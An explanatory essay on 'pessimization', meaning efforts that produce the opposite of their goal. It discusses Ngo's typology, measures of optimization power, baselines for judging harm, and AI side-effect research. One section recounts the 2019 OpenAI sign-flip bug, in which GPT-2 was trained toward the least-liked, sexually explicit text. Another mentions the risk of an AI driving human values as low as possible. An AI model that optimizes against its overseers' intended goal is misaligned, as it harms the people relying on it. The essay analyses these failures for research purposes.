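# Pessimization: bringing about the opposite of a goal, and how this differs from failure, Goodhart effects and backfire

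## What pessimization means and the three forms it takes

Pessimization occurs when effort in the name of a goal leaves that goal worse served than some stated point of comparison, and the effort itself is the cause. The word is the counterpart of "optimization". Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked on AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave it roughly this broad meaning in 2025 on LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and AI. He applies it to individuals, campaigns, firms and governments.

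A town library wants children to read more for pleasure. In spring, a typical child reads by choice for three hours a week. The library starts a summer scheme in which children log their reading time, and those with the highest totals win prizes. By autumn, the children might be reading five hours a week, and the scheme has worked. They might still be reading three, and the library has wasted its prize money. Or they might be reading two because the prizes led them to see reading as a chore they should be paid for, and the scheme has brought about the opposite of its goal.

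G is the true goal, which here is the number of hours children read by choice. M is the proxy, the measurable stand-in that staff watch and reward, which here is the number of hours on the log sheets. The discrepancy between them is ξ (xi), so M = G + ξ. If the sheets average six hours a week but the children really read for two, ξ is four hours of padding. A librarian who looked only at M would report success. But pessimization depends only on G, so it can happen without a misleading proxy. If the children had honestly logged two hours, ξ would be zero and G would still have fallen. Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people make it a target, is therefore only one way to get a bad outcome.

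Suppose reading was falling everywhere that year, and the town's children would have dropped to one hour without the scheme. Two hours is then worse than the spring level of three, but better than what would have happened otherwise. A claim of pessimization has to name its baseline, the situation with which the outcome is compared, because a different baseline can change the verdict. An outcome below the stated baseline, measured in G, is a reversal.

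### Where the word comes from

Programmers used the word well before Ngo did. The Jargon File, a glossary of their slang, lists "pessimal", a Latin-based antonym of "optimal" meaning maximally bad, and "pessimizing compiler". A compiler translates the code a person writes into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also improves those instructions. A pessimizing compiler produces something worse than the straightforward translation. A longer version of the entry, Cool Jargon of the Day's *pessimizing compiler*, adds that the compiler is supposed to improve the program but does the opposite "through excessive cleverness".

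That joke already contains most of the later concept. It has a goal (good code), an effort to reach it, and a baseline, which is the obvious translation a competent person would write by hand. The cleverness itself makes the code worse. The longer entry also mentions a few compilers written to be bad as pranks. Those also produce dreadful code, but the people who wrote them wanted that, so they didn't bring about the opposite of their goal.

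By 2015, programmers also used the verb outside the context of compilers. In September of that year, DaBrain asked other programmers in *what is pessimization* about a comment that recommended a feature of the language C++ because it "makes it less likely to unintentionally pessimize". The feature lets the compiler work out a value's type so the programmer doesn't have to specify it. One reader doubted that the word was a technical term. Another suggested the example of a programmer who wrongly assumes what type of value a function returns, which makes the machine perform a slow, unnecessary conversion. In this usage, a programmer trying to write decent code makes it slower than necessary, without any adversary being involved.

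Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, use "pessimize" for what an adversary does when it works out what you value and then picks the action that leaves you with the least of it. This use revives the old glossary's sense of "maximally bad" and adds an adversary. A pessimizer searches the same options as an optimizer, but for the one that makes some quantity as low as possible instead of as high as possible.

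Yudkowsky (2017) raised a related worry earlier, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*. He used "hyperexistential risk" to mean the danger of an AI whose results would be worse than quickly killing everyone, and argued that designers should keep far away from any design that could lead there. In his example, a machine contains an explicit representation of humanity's exact values, V, but its builders are not yet sure they can get it to pursue V. A machine that can compute V precisely has what it needs to lower V as well as raise it, while a machine with no model of V would have a hard time finding the very worst outcome even if it tried.

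People still use the word in its hostile sense. *peterbarnett's shortform* describes a hypothetical future in which different groups each do as they like with a share of the universe, subject to "rules to prevent extreme suffering, pessimization etc". Here the word is unlikely to mean a campaign that misfired, since it is listed beside extreme suffering as something to forbid.

Ngo grouped cases where people bring about the opposite of their goal by accident with cases where an enemy causes the reversal, and added a third, where a group works against itself. He observes that people with ambitious goals can fail by hardly changing the world or by achieving the opposite of what they wanted, and he thinks the second happens surprisingly often. He doesn't present the idea as new. People already speak of someone as their own worst enemy, and reverse psychology is an attempt to exploit the effect.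 The historian Robert Conquest is credited with the quip that the simplest way to explain a bureaucracy is to assume that a cabal of its enemies controls it. Ngo supports his claim about frequency with many examples from psychology, politics and technology. He doesn't count how often efforts reverse compared with how often they have little effect, so the claim depends on how convincing the examples are.

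The broader definition is also less precise. Yudkowsky and Soares use "pessimization" to mean aiming for the worst possible outcome, while Ngo's use can include quite mild cases, and his examples range from genocide to mean-spirited gossip.

### Direct, indirect and perverse

Direct pessimization is deliberate harm by one party to the interests of another, where the harm is either what the first party wants or the means by which it gets what it wants. Ngo's clearest example is punishment. A state pessimizes a burglar if it punishes him to frighten other burglars, which makes his suffering a means, or because he deserves to suffer, which makes it the purpose. Locking him up only so that he can't burgle anyone for five years doesn't count, because his unhappiness plays no part in the plan. Ngo groups the first two kinds of punishment with sadism and revenge because he says he can't find a principled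 line between hurting people for its own sake and hurting them for advantage. He also concedes that it is hard to distinguish a means from a side effect, and he leaves open borderline cases such as which harms to an enemy country are part of winning a war and which merely accompany it.

Indirect pessimization does not require anyone to be hostile. People who care about a goal develop ideas and tools for affecting it, and others with different purposes then use them to bring about the opposite. Ngo's example is asteroid deflection. A technology that can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can presumably steer one towards it, so people who wanted only safety would also have built a weapon. Dangerous asteroids very rarely arrive on their own, so once the technology exists, the most likely cause of an impact may be somebody aiming one at the Earth. This argument depends on comparing two small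 probabilities, the natural rate of impacts and the rate of catastrophic misuse, and Ngo does not estimate the second.

In perverse pessimization, a group nominally devoted to a goal itself works against it. Ngo's example is the environmental movement's opposition to nuclear power and often even to solar and wind projects. He explains this partly by a fear of success, because a coalition that owes its standing to a problem could lose that standing if outsiders solve it.

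*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a critical reply on the same forum, accepts the same record but attributes it to a few wrong judgements about nuclear power and to planning laws that magnified their effects by favouring local objectors. If the campaigners honestly believed that reactors were bad for the environment, they made a mistake, perhaps a terrible one, but they were not sabotaging their own cause. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing what motivated the campaigners, and neither side offers much evidence on that.

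Some of the confusion comes from inconsistent definitions of the perverse form. Ngo introduces it as a case where the group is actively trying to achieve the opposite of its nominal goal. He later describes it as the group directly causing the opposite, which is weaker, though he glosses that as self-sabotage. The reply uses a still looser definition, any case where an organization nominally dedicated to X ends up causing not-X. On that reading, the builders of the asteroid defence would also be perverse pessimizers if someone misused their work, and the line between indirect and perverse would disappear. The stricter wording keeps the three forms separate because it requires the group itself to be working against its nominal goal.

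The three forms also differ in grammar. Direct pessimization takes an object, as in "A pessimizes B". Ngo calls this relationship transitive, in the grammatical rather than the logical sense. Perverse pessimization is reflexive, so one says that B pessimized itself, or simply that B pessimized. The indirect form fits neither pattern neatly, because other people do the damage, yet Ngo describes it as something B does to itself. The verb applies to B because B's own actions made the damage much easier.

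This is why Ngo excludes some harms. Suppose the library's scheme was sensible, but a games company released an irresistible game in June and the children stopped reading. The company harmed the library's goal while pursuing its own, without considering the library at all. Depending on the details, Ngo would call that an accident, negligence or constructive malice, but not pessimization. If the library had invited the company to supply the prizes, and the children had gone home with the game, it would be the indirect form of pessimization. The company's motives would be the same, but the library's own effort would have brought the game to the children.

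### A working definition

Ngo himself treats the concept as unfinished. In the discussion under *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* he wrote that he hopes to pin down its mechanisms more formally, and that if he can't, this should count as a significant strike against it. Meanwhile it helps to have a test that one can apply to a case without first settling anybody's motives. From here on, an effort counts as pessimization when four conditions hold:

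1. Someone holds or professes a goal.
2. Someone makes an effort in the name of that goal.
3. The goal ends below a stated baseline.
4. The effort itself caused this.

The words "or professes" in the first condition cover the perverse form. A faction that has quietly stopped wanting what its charter promises still raises money and recruits members in the name of that goal, so it pessimizes the goal if it brings about the opposite. The second condition rules out neglect, so a library that does nothing while reading declines has failed at its goal but has not pessimized it.

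The third condition separates reversal from falling short of a goal. If the library started at three hours, hoped for five and got three and a half, it fell short but still improved.

Most real arguments will be about the fourth condition. In one of the critical reply's alternative explanations, this condition isn't met. Activists get deeply involved with a problem, the problem gets worse, and onlookers connect the two, although things would have turned out much the same without the activists. If that is true of a given movement, the movement has not pessimized anything, however embarrassing its record looks. The example of the games company that turned up uninvited is similar, because reading fell during the scheme but the scheme didn't cause the fall.

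The four conditions do not require bad intentions or the worst possible result. They also describe one outcome at a time. An effort can meet all four through bad luck alone, and a string of such cases would not show that efforts of that kind tend to bring about the opposite of their goals. Separate evidence is needed to show that such a tendency exists and that adversaries, publicity or the internal politics of groups produce it.

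The definition is narrower than Ngo's in one place. Much of what he calls direct pessimization fails the second and fourth conditions, because nothing the victims did in the name of the goal provoked the attack. When a terrorist bombs a market, the victims' interests are pessimized in the sense Yudkowsky and Soares use, but not through any effort of their own. The direct form meets the conditions only when the victim's own effort provoked the attack. For example, a government might impose sanctions on a hostile neighbour to make its own citizens safer. The neighbour retaliates with the aim of hurting them, the conflict escalates into war, and the citizens are in more danger than if the government had left the neighbour alone. This pessimization is direct because the neighbour intended the harm, and it meets the conditions because the government's effort to protect its citizens provoked the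 retaliation.

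## Whose goal it is and what counts as its opposite

Ngo writes the opposite of a goal X as ~X, which in logic means "not X". ~X can mean at least four things. In the library example, reading starts at three hours a week and the librarians hope for five.

- Non-achievement: the children read for less than five hours. This is what "not X" means in logic, and it includes four and a half hours, which would delight the librarians.
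- Reversal: the children read for less than the baseline, here the spring level of three hours.
- The worst case: G falls to its minimum, and the children don't read at all.
- A rival's success: a games company wants the children to spend the summer on its new game, and they do.

The company can succeed without hindering the library's goal. If the children give up television to play the game, the company succeeds and they might still read for three and a half hours. Reading could also collapse without any rival gaining, for example if the children stared out of the window instead.

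Ngo switches between these meanings in his examples. He means the worst case when he describes an enemy choosing whatever harms your interests the most. He relies on the logical sense when he warns that an argument from X to Y also gives people who dislike Y an argument against X, because that inference is valid only in the logical sense. He means reversal when he retells the (probably invented) story of officials whose campaign against cobras left them with more cobras, since he stresses that the number rose instead of merely failing to fall.

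The ambiguity matters to the dispute over whether the concept adds anything. If "not X" means any outcome short of the aim, pessimization is just ordinary failure, and the critics are right by definition. If it means only the worst case, almost nothing qualifies, since even a disastrous reading scheme leaves some children reading. If it means a rival's success, it excludes the many schemes that go wrong without a rival. Reversal is the best general test because it excludes improvements that are smaller than hoped but includes moderate harm. It requires a baseline and a goal that can be met to different degrees.

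Some goals, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth, don't seem to come in degrees. In such cases G can be the probability of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deflection system raises the chance of a catastrophic impact this century from one in a million to three in a million. The builders will almost certainly still get what they wanted, but they have made it less likely. Nobody could establish that just by observing whether an asteroid hits.

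### Measuring how far down an outcome lies

A reversal can result from blundering or from something that steers towards the worst outcome. One way to tell these apart is to ask how likely chance was to produce an outcome that bad. Zack_M_Davis points out in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* that someone who answers true-or-false questions at random still gets half of them right, and that faulty reasoning doesn't reliably produce false conclusions. Getting every answer wrong on a long test takes either remarkable luck or enough knowledge to get every answer right.

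Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a way to put a number on the successful version of this. First rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them. Then count those that rank at least as high as the one the agent got, and divide by the total:

optimization power = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high ÷ all possible outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the target was half as large. If some outcomes are more likely than others without optimization, one adds up their probabilities instead of counting the outcomes.

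The reverse measure counts the outcomes ranked at least as low as the actual one. Yudkowsky didn't give a formula for it in that post, but two weeks later, in *Worse Than Random* (2008), he described states as "anti-optimized" when they are much worse than average. His example is standing in the middle of a lava pit, where running around at random would be an improvement.

A test with ten true-or-false questions has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible answer sheets. Ranking them by the number of correct answers gives these scores:

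| Correct answers | Sheets at least as good | Upward score (bits) | Sheets at least as bad | Downward score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10.00 | 1,024 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 56 | 4.19 | 1,013 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 638 | 0.68 | 638 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1,013 | 0.02 | 56 | 4.19 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0.00 | 1 | 10.00 |

A student who guesses every answer on a ten-question true/false test has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all wrong. If someone does get them all wrong, the teacher should look for an explanation other than ignorance. Perhaps the student knew the subject perfectly but mixed up the boxes for "true" and "false".

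A result's rarity isn't enough to show that an optimizer produced it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that if any real optimizer would have managed at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces such a result only once in 1,024 tries. Another objected that the number of bits seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. For example, the maximum score on this test is ten bits, however much the test-taker knows.

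By this measure, a terrible outcome can also be weak evidence of steering, because a process with no aim will probably end up near the bottom when most outcomes are bad. Suppose there are 1,024 ways to put a clock back together, and 1,000 of them leave it stopped. Someone takes a working clock apart, hoping to make it keep better time, and reassembles it at random. The clock has a 98% chance of stopping. If it stops, the effort has caused the worst outcome, so this is a reversal, but the downward score is only −log₂(1,000/1,024), or about 0.03 bits.

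A plan can also be worse than random without bringing about the opposite of its goal. Yudkowsky imagines someone who tries to open a lock with 160,000 possible combinations by entering 0-0-0-0 over and over. After the first attempt fails, a random guess would be better than another 0-0-0-0. But repeating 0-0-0-0 only leaves the lock shut, as it was at the start.

### The sign error of 2019

Probably the clearest literal inversion of a goal in machine learning happened at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" style. People picked the best continuation from each set of four. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives each text a number, r, predicting how much people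 would like it. They then adjusted the language model to produce text with a higher r.

Chasing r by itself tends to ruin the prose. When the researchers trained a model to please an automatic judge of sentiment, with nothing to hold it back, it wrote strings such as "These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which wrote fluent English. The quantity they meant to maximize was

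R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where ρ is the probability the original model gives to a text, π is the probability the model in training gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, because reversing all of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for unpleasant text and also for drifting away from English. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too. The two minus signs on that term cancel, which leaves

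−r − β log(π/ρ)

Ziegler and colleagues describe the bug only in words, but this is the simplest algebra that fits their description. With the bug, training pushed the model toward the text people would like least while still keeping it close to natural language.

With the intended reward, the optimal model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β), where ρ is the original model's probability for that text and r is the reward. With both signs flipped, the probability is proportional to ρ·e^(−r/β). Both formulas include ρ, so nonsense that the original model would almost never write stays rare. But among fluent texts, a lower reward now makes a text more likely.

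The researchers had told the people comparing the texts to treat sexually explicit continuations, even cheerful ones, as strongly negative. So the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt an assembly line, would have let the people rating the texts stop the training.

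The researchers' own training produced the opposite of their goal, and no rival wanted that outcome. The downward score also depends on how one counts the possible outcomes. If every string of characters counts equally, almost all strings are gibberish, so a model that produced gibberish would have done no more than an aimless process does. Fluent obscenity in reply to an innocent passage is much rarer, whether one counts strings equally or weights them by how likely the original model was to write them. Producing it reliably took optimization guided by the reward model, which is the kind of danger Yudkowsky had raised in 2017.

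This was one faulty run with a long-obsolete model. It shows that a literal inversion can happen without malice, but we can't infer from it how common such inversions are.

### Professed and actual goals

The OpenAI researchers' goal is not in doubt, but an organization's goal is often harder to identify. Suppose a games company sets up a Summer Reading League because it expects the League to make reading so tedious that children will turn to games. Reading drops from three hours to two. The League has pessimized its professed goal, but the company has succeeded. Volunteers who joined because they love books have helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted. All three descriptions are true, so a claim of pessimization has to specify whose goal it is about.

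One can judge an organization by its results without asking about its motives. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organizations, coined the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID). According to Quality Digest, he held that "a good observer will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". In *What is cybernetics?*, an address he gave in Spain, Beer (2002) recommended the slogan as a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions.

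Beer's own illustrations were partly jokes. When his car broke down, he found that the manufacturer was slow to move spare parts between repair shops. The company may have been trying to tie up less money in stock, but to Beer, who was waiting for his car, it was a system for not supplying spare parts. He acknowledged that the observer supplies the purpose, and the company's accountant would presumably have seen a different one.

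The slogan is useful as a reminder to look at results. Taken literally, though, it would make pessimization impossible, because a body whose purpose is whatever it does can never bring about the opposite of its purpose. Ngo mentions the slogan as a familiar way of describing systems that work against their nominal purpose, but anyone who uses it that way still has to compare what the system does with its nominal purpose.

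Yudkowsky faced a similar problem with his measure, which needs a ranking of outcomes before it can give a score. Suppose thirty coin flips produce some random-looking sequence. If we may say afterwards that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, we can credit it with thirty bits of optimization. He answers that we should attribute a goal to a mind only if knowing what it wants and how powerful it is makes the total description of events shorter, including events that haven't happened yet. We have no reason to say that a coin that always lands heads wants heads, because "it always lands heads" already describes everything it does.

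Scott Alexander criticized the slogan in 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that by its logic, a cancer hospital exists to cure two-thirds of its patients and New York's buses exist to emit carbon dioxide. The hospital's staff are trying to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to cure. The buses' emissions are a side effect of moving people. A list of a system's effects doesn't distinguish intended results from failures and side effects.

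Many readers defended a weaker version, that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, it is worth considering whether it is succeeding at a hidden one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agreed that this is worth considering but denied that it is the only explanation. The problem may be hard, or special interests may have bent the system away from its original goal. His example was Iran's intelligence agency, which has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. Someone who assumes that the agency wants to keep them out can still predict its behaviour well, for example that it will question staff and try to intercept messages. Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect these actions rather than unrelated ones.

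This is much like Yudkowsky's test, and gives a practical way to investigate a suspected hidden aim. The League's organizers could have made reading tedious by accident. If a volunteer offers them a more enjoyable scheme at no extra cost, organizers who want children to read have good reason to accept it, while organizers who want to sell games will look for an excuse to refuse. One refusal proves little, since they may distrust the volunteer or dislike change, but a long run of refusals would be hard to explain as incompetence.

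Alexander also asked which system and which effect people mean. In a country with a bureau for affordable housing, houses may become less affordable even if the bureau makes them slightly cheaper than they would otherwise be, because planning rules and investors push prices up much more. The government as a whole might even want high prices when the bureau doesn't.

Conquest's quip about bureaucracies and a cabal of their enemies, often called his third law, goes further than Beer's slogan, because it makes the hidden aim hostile. Conquest may well have said something of the kind, but the evidence is secondhand. Vogel (2018), in *Tracking down Conquest's law on organisations*, found only secondary sources, most notably a short piece John Derbyshire posted in 2003. WIST (2014), a website of quotations, has an older version from Kingsley Amis's *Memoirs* of 1991, where it is Conquest's second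 law: "Every organization appears to be headed by secret agents of its opponents."

In Amis's version, an organization only *appears* to have enemies in charge, which could be true of one that merely bungles. The later version uses the enemies to explain the organization's behavior, so it must also fit what the organization gets right. Enemies in charge of the library could sell the books, so they would have little reason to stop at an ill-judged prize scheme. If real enemies did take charge, the disaster for the goal in the library's charter would be their success. An organization can also drift towards such a result without a cabal, if it promotes people who work against its stated goal.

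### Goals with several parts

Even when everyone agrees whose goal is at stake, one part of it can improve while another gets worse. Suppose the librarians want children to read more and to enjoy it. Over the summer, reading rises from three hours a week to five, but enjoyment falls from eight to six on a ten-point scale. If w is the value of one point of enjoyment, measured in hours of reading, then G has changed by 2 − 2w. The scheme is an improvement if w is below 1 and a reversal if it is above 1. A critic who chooses w after seeing the results can reach either verdict, and choosing it then is the same mistake as choosing a purpose to match the outcome.

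The librarians should therefore agree on the weights beforehand. If they can't, they can report each part separately and say that enjoyment fell while reading time rose. Without weights, they can call the whole goal reversed only if at least one part got worse and none improved. Some parts may also be minimum requirements, and no gain elsewhere can make up for missing one.

Ziegler and colleagues had a real case of this in the same work as the sign error, when they trained GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. One version learned by imitating human-written summaries, and another learned from human comparisons between summaries. Human judges preferred the second version's summaries for 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles. The second version was also far more accurate when the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. It had 26 accurate summaries of Reddit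 posts and 29 of news articles, while the first version had 8 and 19.

It achieved much of this by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Its average score on ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, fell from 11.9 to 11.2 on Reddit and from 31.1 to 28.7 on news.

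Whether that counts as a reversal depends partly on what the researchers wanted. They said their goal was a reward defined by human judgement, not ROUGE, and they had never told the judges to penalize copying. By that standard, the second version was a clear improvement. But they also admitted a mismatch between the quality they had hoped the model would learn and what the judges rewarded, so they weren't satisfied with the preference score either. The fall in ROUGE also depends on which model is used as the baseline. The version trained on comparisons scored higher than GPT-2 did before any training in summarization, with ROUGE rising from 10.6 to 11.2 on Reddit and from 20.6 to 28.7 on news.

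## The baseline: worse compared with what

An industrial valley has a pollution index of 100. Some residents start a campaign to lower it and forecast that it will fall to 80 in five years. Five years later it is 120. New factories opened over those years, and if nobody had campaigned, the index would have reached 130. A more experienced group had been planning a campaign that would have held the index to 110, but dropped the idea when the residents started first. In hindsight, the best plan anyone could have carried out with the same money would have lowered the index to 70.

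A lower index is better, so the campaign did worse than every baseline below 120.

| Baseline | Index | The actual 120 is | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 100 | 20 worse | Reversal |
| No effort by anyone | 130 | 10 better | Partial success |
| Likely replacement | 110 | 10 worse | Reversal, if the campaign kept the other group out |
| Best available option | 70 | 50 worse | Failure to do the best possible |
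| The plan's own forecast | 80 | 40 worse | Failure to meet the plan |

The starting state is easy to look up, and comparing against it matches what residents notice: the air has got dirtier. But using it as the baseline attributes the new factories' pollution to the campaign. It can also hide damage. Suppose the factories had been closing instead, and the index would have dropped to 60 without a campaign. A clumsy campaign that slowed the closures and left the index at 90 would look like a ten-point success. The working definition guards against blaming the campaign for the factories, because its fourth condition requires the effort itself to have caused the drop in G. The residents didn't build the factories, so the rise from 100 to 120 doesn't show that they pessimized anything.

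The campaign's effect is the difference between 120 and what the figure would have been without it. That second figure is the natural baseline for pessimization, but nobody can observe it. Someone has to estimate it, often someone with a stake in the answer. If the estimate is 130 but the true figure was 115, the campaign did harm.

"Without it" is also ambiguous. It could mean that nobody campaigns or only that these residents don't. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the second reading to define harm by an AI agent. Its "baseline value" is what people would get if they never deployed the agent and carried on by themselves, and performance below that is detrimental. On the same reading, the valley's baseline depends on the probability q that the experienced group would have gone ahead. The expected index without the residents is 130 − 20q,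 so the residents improved matters if q is below one half and made them worse if it is above.

The replacement baseline is useful to a donor choosing between two groups, but it misleads when the replacement is imaginary, because it is easy to invent a group that makes no mistakes. People who disagree about whether activist movements bring about the opposite of their goals are partly disagreeing about this comparison. If the experienced group had never planned anything, we could conclude from its hypothetical 110 that the residents were less skilful, but not that they did any damage.

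Comparing an outcome with the best available option helps people learn what to do next time, but it is useless as a test for reversal because almost every human effort falls short of the best possible. Marklund and colleagues raise this objection to the many theoretical results that measure an AI's performance against the optimum, since that comparison doesn't show whether a system is helpful or harmful. A forecast is a flawed baseline because the planners choose it. The residents missed theirs by 40 points, but the same air would have counted as a success if they had made a modest promise of 125. If either baseline were used to define reversal, we would return to the logical sense of "not X", in which any disappointment counts as the opposite of the goal.

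### How far below

A result slightly worse than the no-effort baseline may not matter much, as in Marklund and colleagues' example of a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure severity, they need a second reference point. They use the "orthogonal value", which is roughly what the world would be worth if its arrangement had nothing to do with anyone's wishes. They reject the worst possible outcome because it represents a malicious agent, while the AI they worry about does its damage as a by-product of some other aim.

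They illustrate this with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build things out of blocks. Someone has spent a long time building a city, and the designer of an AI assistant has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible city is one in which every building looks like a giant spider. If one filled the whole map with random blocks, the city would be gone, but there would almost certainly be no spider buildings either. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

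V ≤ V₀ − η(V₀ − V⊥)

where V₀ is the baseline value and V⊥ the orthogonal value. At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the world better than an arbitrary one.

In a toy example on a 48-by-48 grid, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good position people have already reached, and 3.7 comes from the improvements they would go on to make. An agent that froze everything in place would therefore score 4.1. It would be harmless compared with the starting state, but it would have destroyed nearly half of the value people could otherwise expect.

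### Gains first, losses later

Whether the valley's campaign made things worse also depends on the date of the comparison. Suppose the residents achieved their 120 by getting filters fitted to some old power stations. The filters cut emissions, but they also gave the owners a reason to keep the stations running. Without the campaign, the stations would have closed in year seven and the index would have dropped to 90 by year ten, instead of 115. The campaign was ten points better than no effort in year five and 25 points worse in year ten.

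Adding up the effects requires deciding how much later years count. Economists and AI researchers often use a discount factor γ, so that an effect t years away counts for γᵗ of its size. For the two readings alone, the total is 10γ⁵ − 25γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.9, this is about −2.8, a reversal. With γ = 0.8, it is about +0.6, a small success. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.83. No fact about the air in the valley can settle which factor is right, so the residents have to choose one, or at least name the year they care about, before they know which answer suits them.

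### Expected and actual reversal

Suppose the filter campaign had an 80% chance of bringing the index to 110 and a 20% chance of provoking the factory owners into a lawsuit that would overturn the existing limits and send the index to 160. The expected index was 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 160 = 120, ten points better than the 130 that would have followed from no effort. If the lawsuit happens, the index ends up 30 points worse than that 130, which is an actual reversal but not an expected one. A reckless campaign with an expected index of 140 would be an expected reversal even if the index happened to end at 110.

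Expected reversals matter more when the question is whether efforts of some kind *tend* to bring about the opposite of their goals. Marklund and colleagues also judge performance in expectation, averaging over everything the designer is unsure of before starting work. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also uses an expectation, with an explicit baseline. It defines the harm an AI expects from a decision as how much higher someone's expected welfare would be if the AI had made a stated default decision instead.

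Actual reversals raise a further difficulty if the world is chancy. "The index would have reached 130" then seems to have no definite truth value, since the weather, the factory owners' decisions and everything else could have gone many ways. In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) argue that on the standard theory of what would have happened, this makes the value of any event for a person wildly indeterminate, anywhere from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. Avoiding that result requires a theory that permits us to ignore atypical scenarios. People already ignore them in practice. An analyst who says "130" usually means something like the middle of a range, and a careful one gives the range. If it runs from 115 to 145, the most anyone can say is that 120 was probably an improvement.

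### Harm that would have happened anyway

Philosophers have studied the same comparison as the counterfactual comparative account of harm. As Hanna (2015) roughly states it in *Harm*, an event is harmful overall for someone if that person would have been better off had it not occurred. The comparison is with the closest possible world, the one most like ours in which the event is missing. This account applies the no-effort baseline to a single person, and its standard counterexamples are also problems for applying that baseline to campaigns.

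In one of them, Ben Bradley's, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no overall harm. Bradley finds that absurd. Hanna replies by distinguishing overall harm from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits the patient overall. Likewise, the heart attack is harmful in some respect, because it hurts and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprive Batman of his future, but it isn't harmful overall unless it hurts more than the cannonball would have. Hanna thinks this explains why Batman wouldn't much care which of the two killed him if he knew he was about to die either way.

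In preemption, one cause produces an effect just before another would have. Suppose that, in a different year, the valley's campaigners persuade the council to shut a gas-fired power station. Coal takes its place and the index rises from 100 to 120. But the owner had already decided to shut the station a week later. Compared with no effort, the campaign did nothing to the index, so it isn't a reversal by that baseline. In a valley where the owner had no such plan, though, the same campaign would have raised the index by 20 points. Someone trying to learn whether such campaigns tend to raise the index should therefore count this one as some evidence that they do, even though it made no difference here.

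Other philosophers change the account so that preempted harms count fully. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version in which an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than they were before (a historical baseline). By that standard the campaign did harm the valley, because the index stood at 100 and the campaigners' closure raised it. This version combines the starting state with a causal requirement, as the working definition does when the starting level is the stated baseline. It gives a natural answer in cases of preemption, but it has trouble with the filters, where the index might never fall below its starting level although it would have dropped without them.

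Alastair Norcross describes a man called Knight who loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have dismembered Phil. Compared with what Knight would otherwise have done, the choking was a benefit. Hanna accepts that conclusion if Knight couldn't have controlled himself any better. But if Knight acted freely, Hanna thinks we should compare the choking with a world in which he doesn't try to hurt Phil at all, because hurting Phil was his more basic intention and choking was one way to do it.

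A campaign could use Knight's defence. Its leaders might say they had considered a much worse plan, which would have sent the index to 150, so the valley's residents should be grateful that it was only 120. To rule this out, the no-effort baseline has to remove the whole campaign, not just replace the tactic its leaders chose with the next one on their list.

The account also seems to turn missed benefits into harms. In another of Bradley's examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman's change of mind harmed him, which strikes Bradley as wrong. Hanna accepts that it harmed Robin a little, provided that Batman would have handed the clubs over, but denies that every missed benefit is a harm. If Batman briefly considers giving Robin the Batmobile and decides against it, the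 closest world without that decision may be one where he never had the idea. We should treat the experienced group's 110 the same way. The group's campaign belongs in the world without the residents' campaign if the group had hired staff and booked a hall, but not if one member had once mentioned the idea over dinner.

Norcross concluded that harm is always relative to an "appropriate alternative", which depends on the conversation, and that this makes harm unfit for a basic role in ethics. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, is less pessimistic. He attributes the counterexamples to the mistake of judging every act by the same criterion, and argues that each situation raises a question to which only some alternatives are relevant. This seems right for the valley. A donor wants to know which group to fund, a resident whether to move away, and a planner whether the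 forecasting model is accurate. They can use different baselines without disagreeing, as long as they don't all report their answers as "the campaign backfired".

### The same choice in research on side effects

AI researchers had to choose a baseline when they tried to build agents that don't cause needless damage. Such an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward is only for carrying a box across a room, the agent has no reason to walk around a vase that is in the way. Listing everything it shouldn't break would take forever, so researchers subtract a general penalty for changing the world. The agent then receives

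r − β·d(s, s′)

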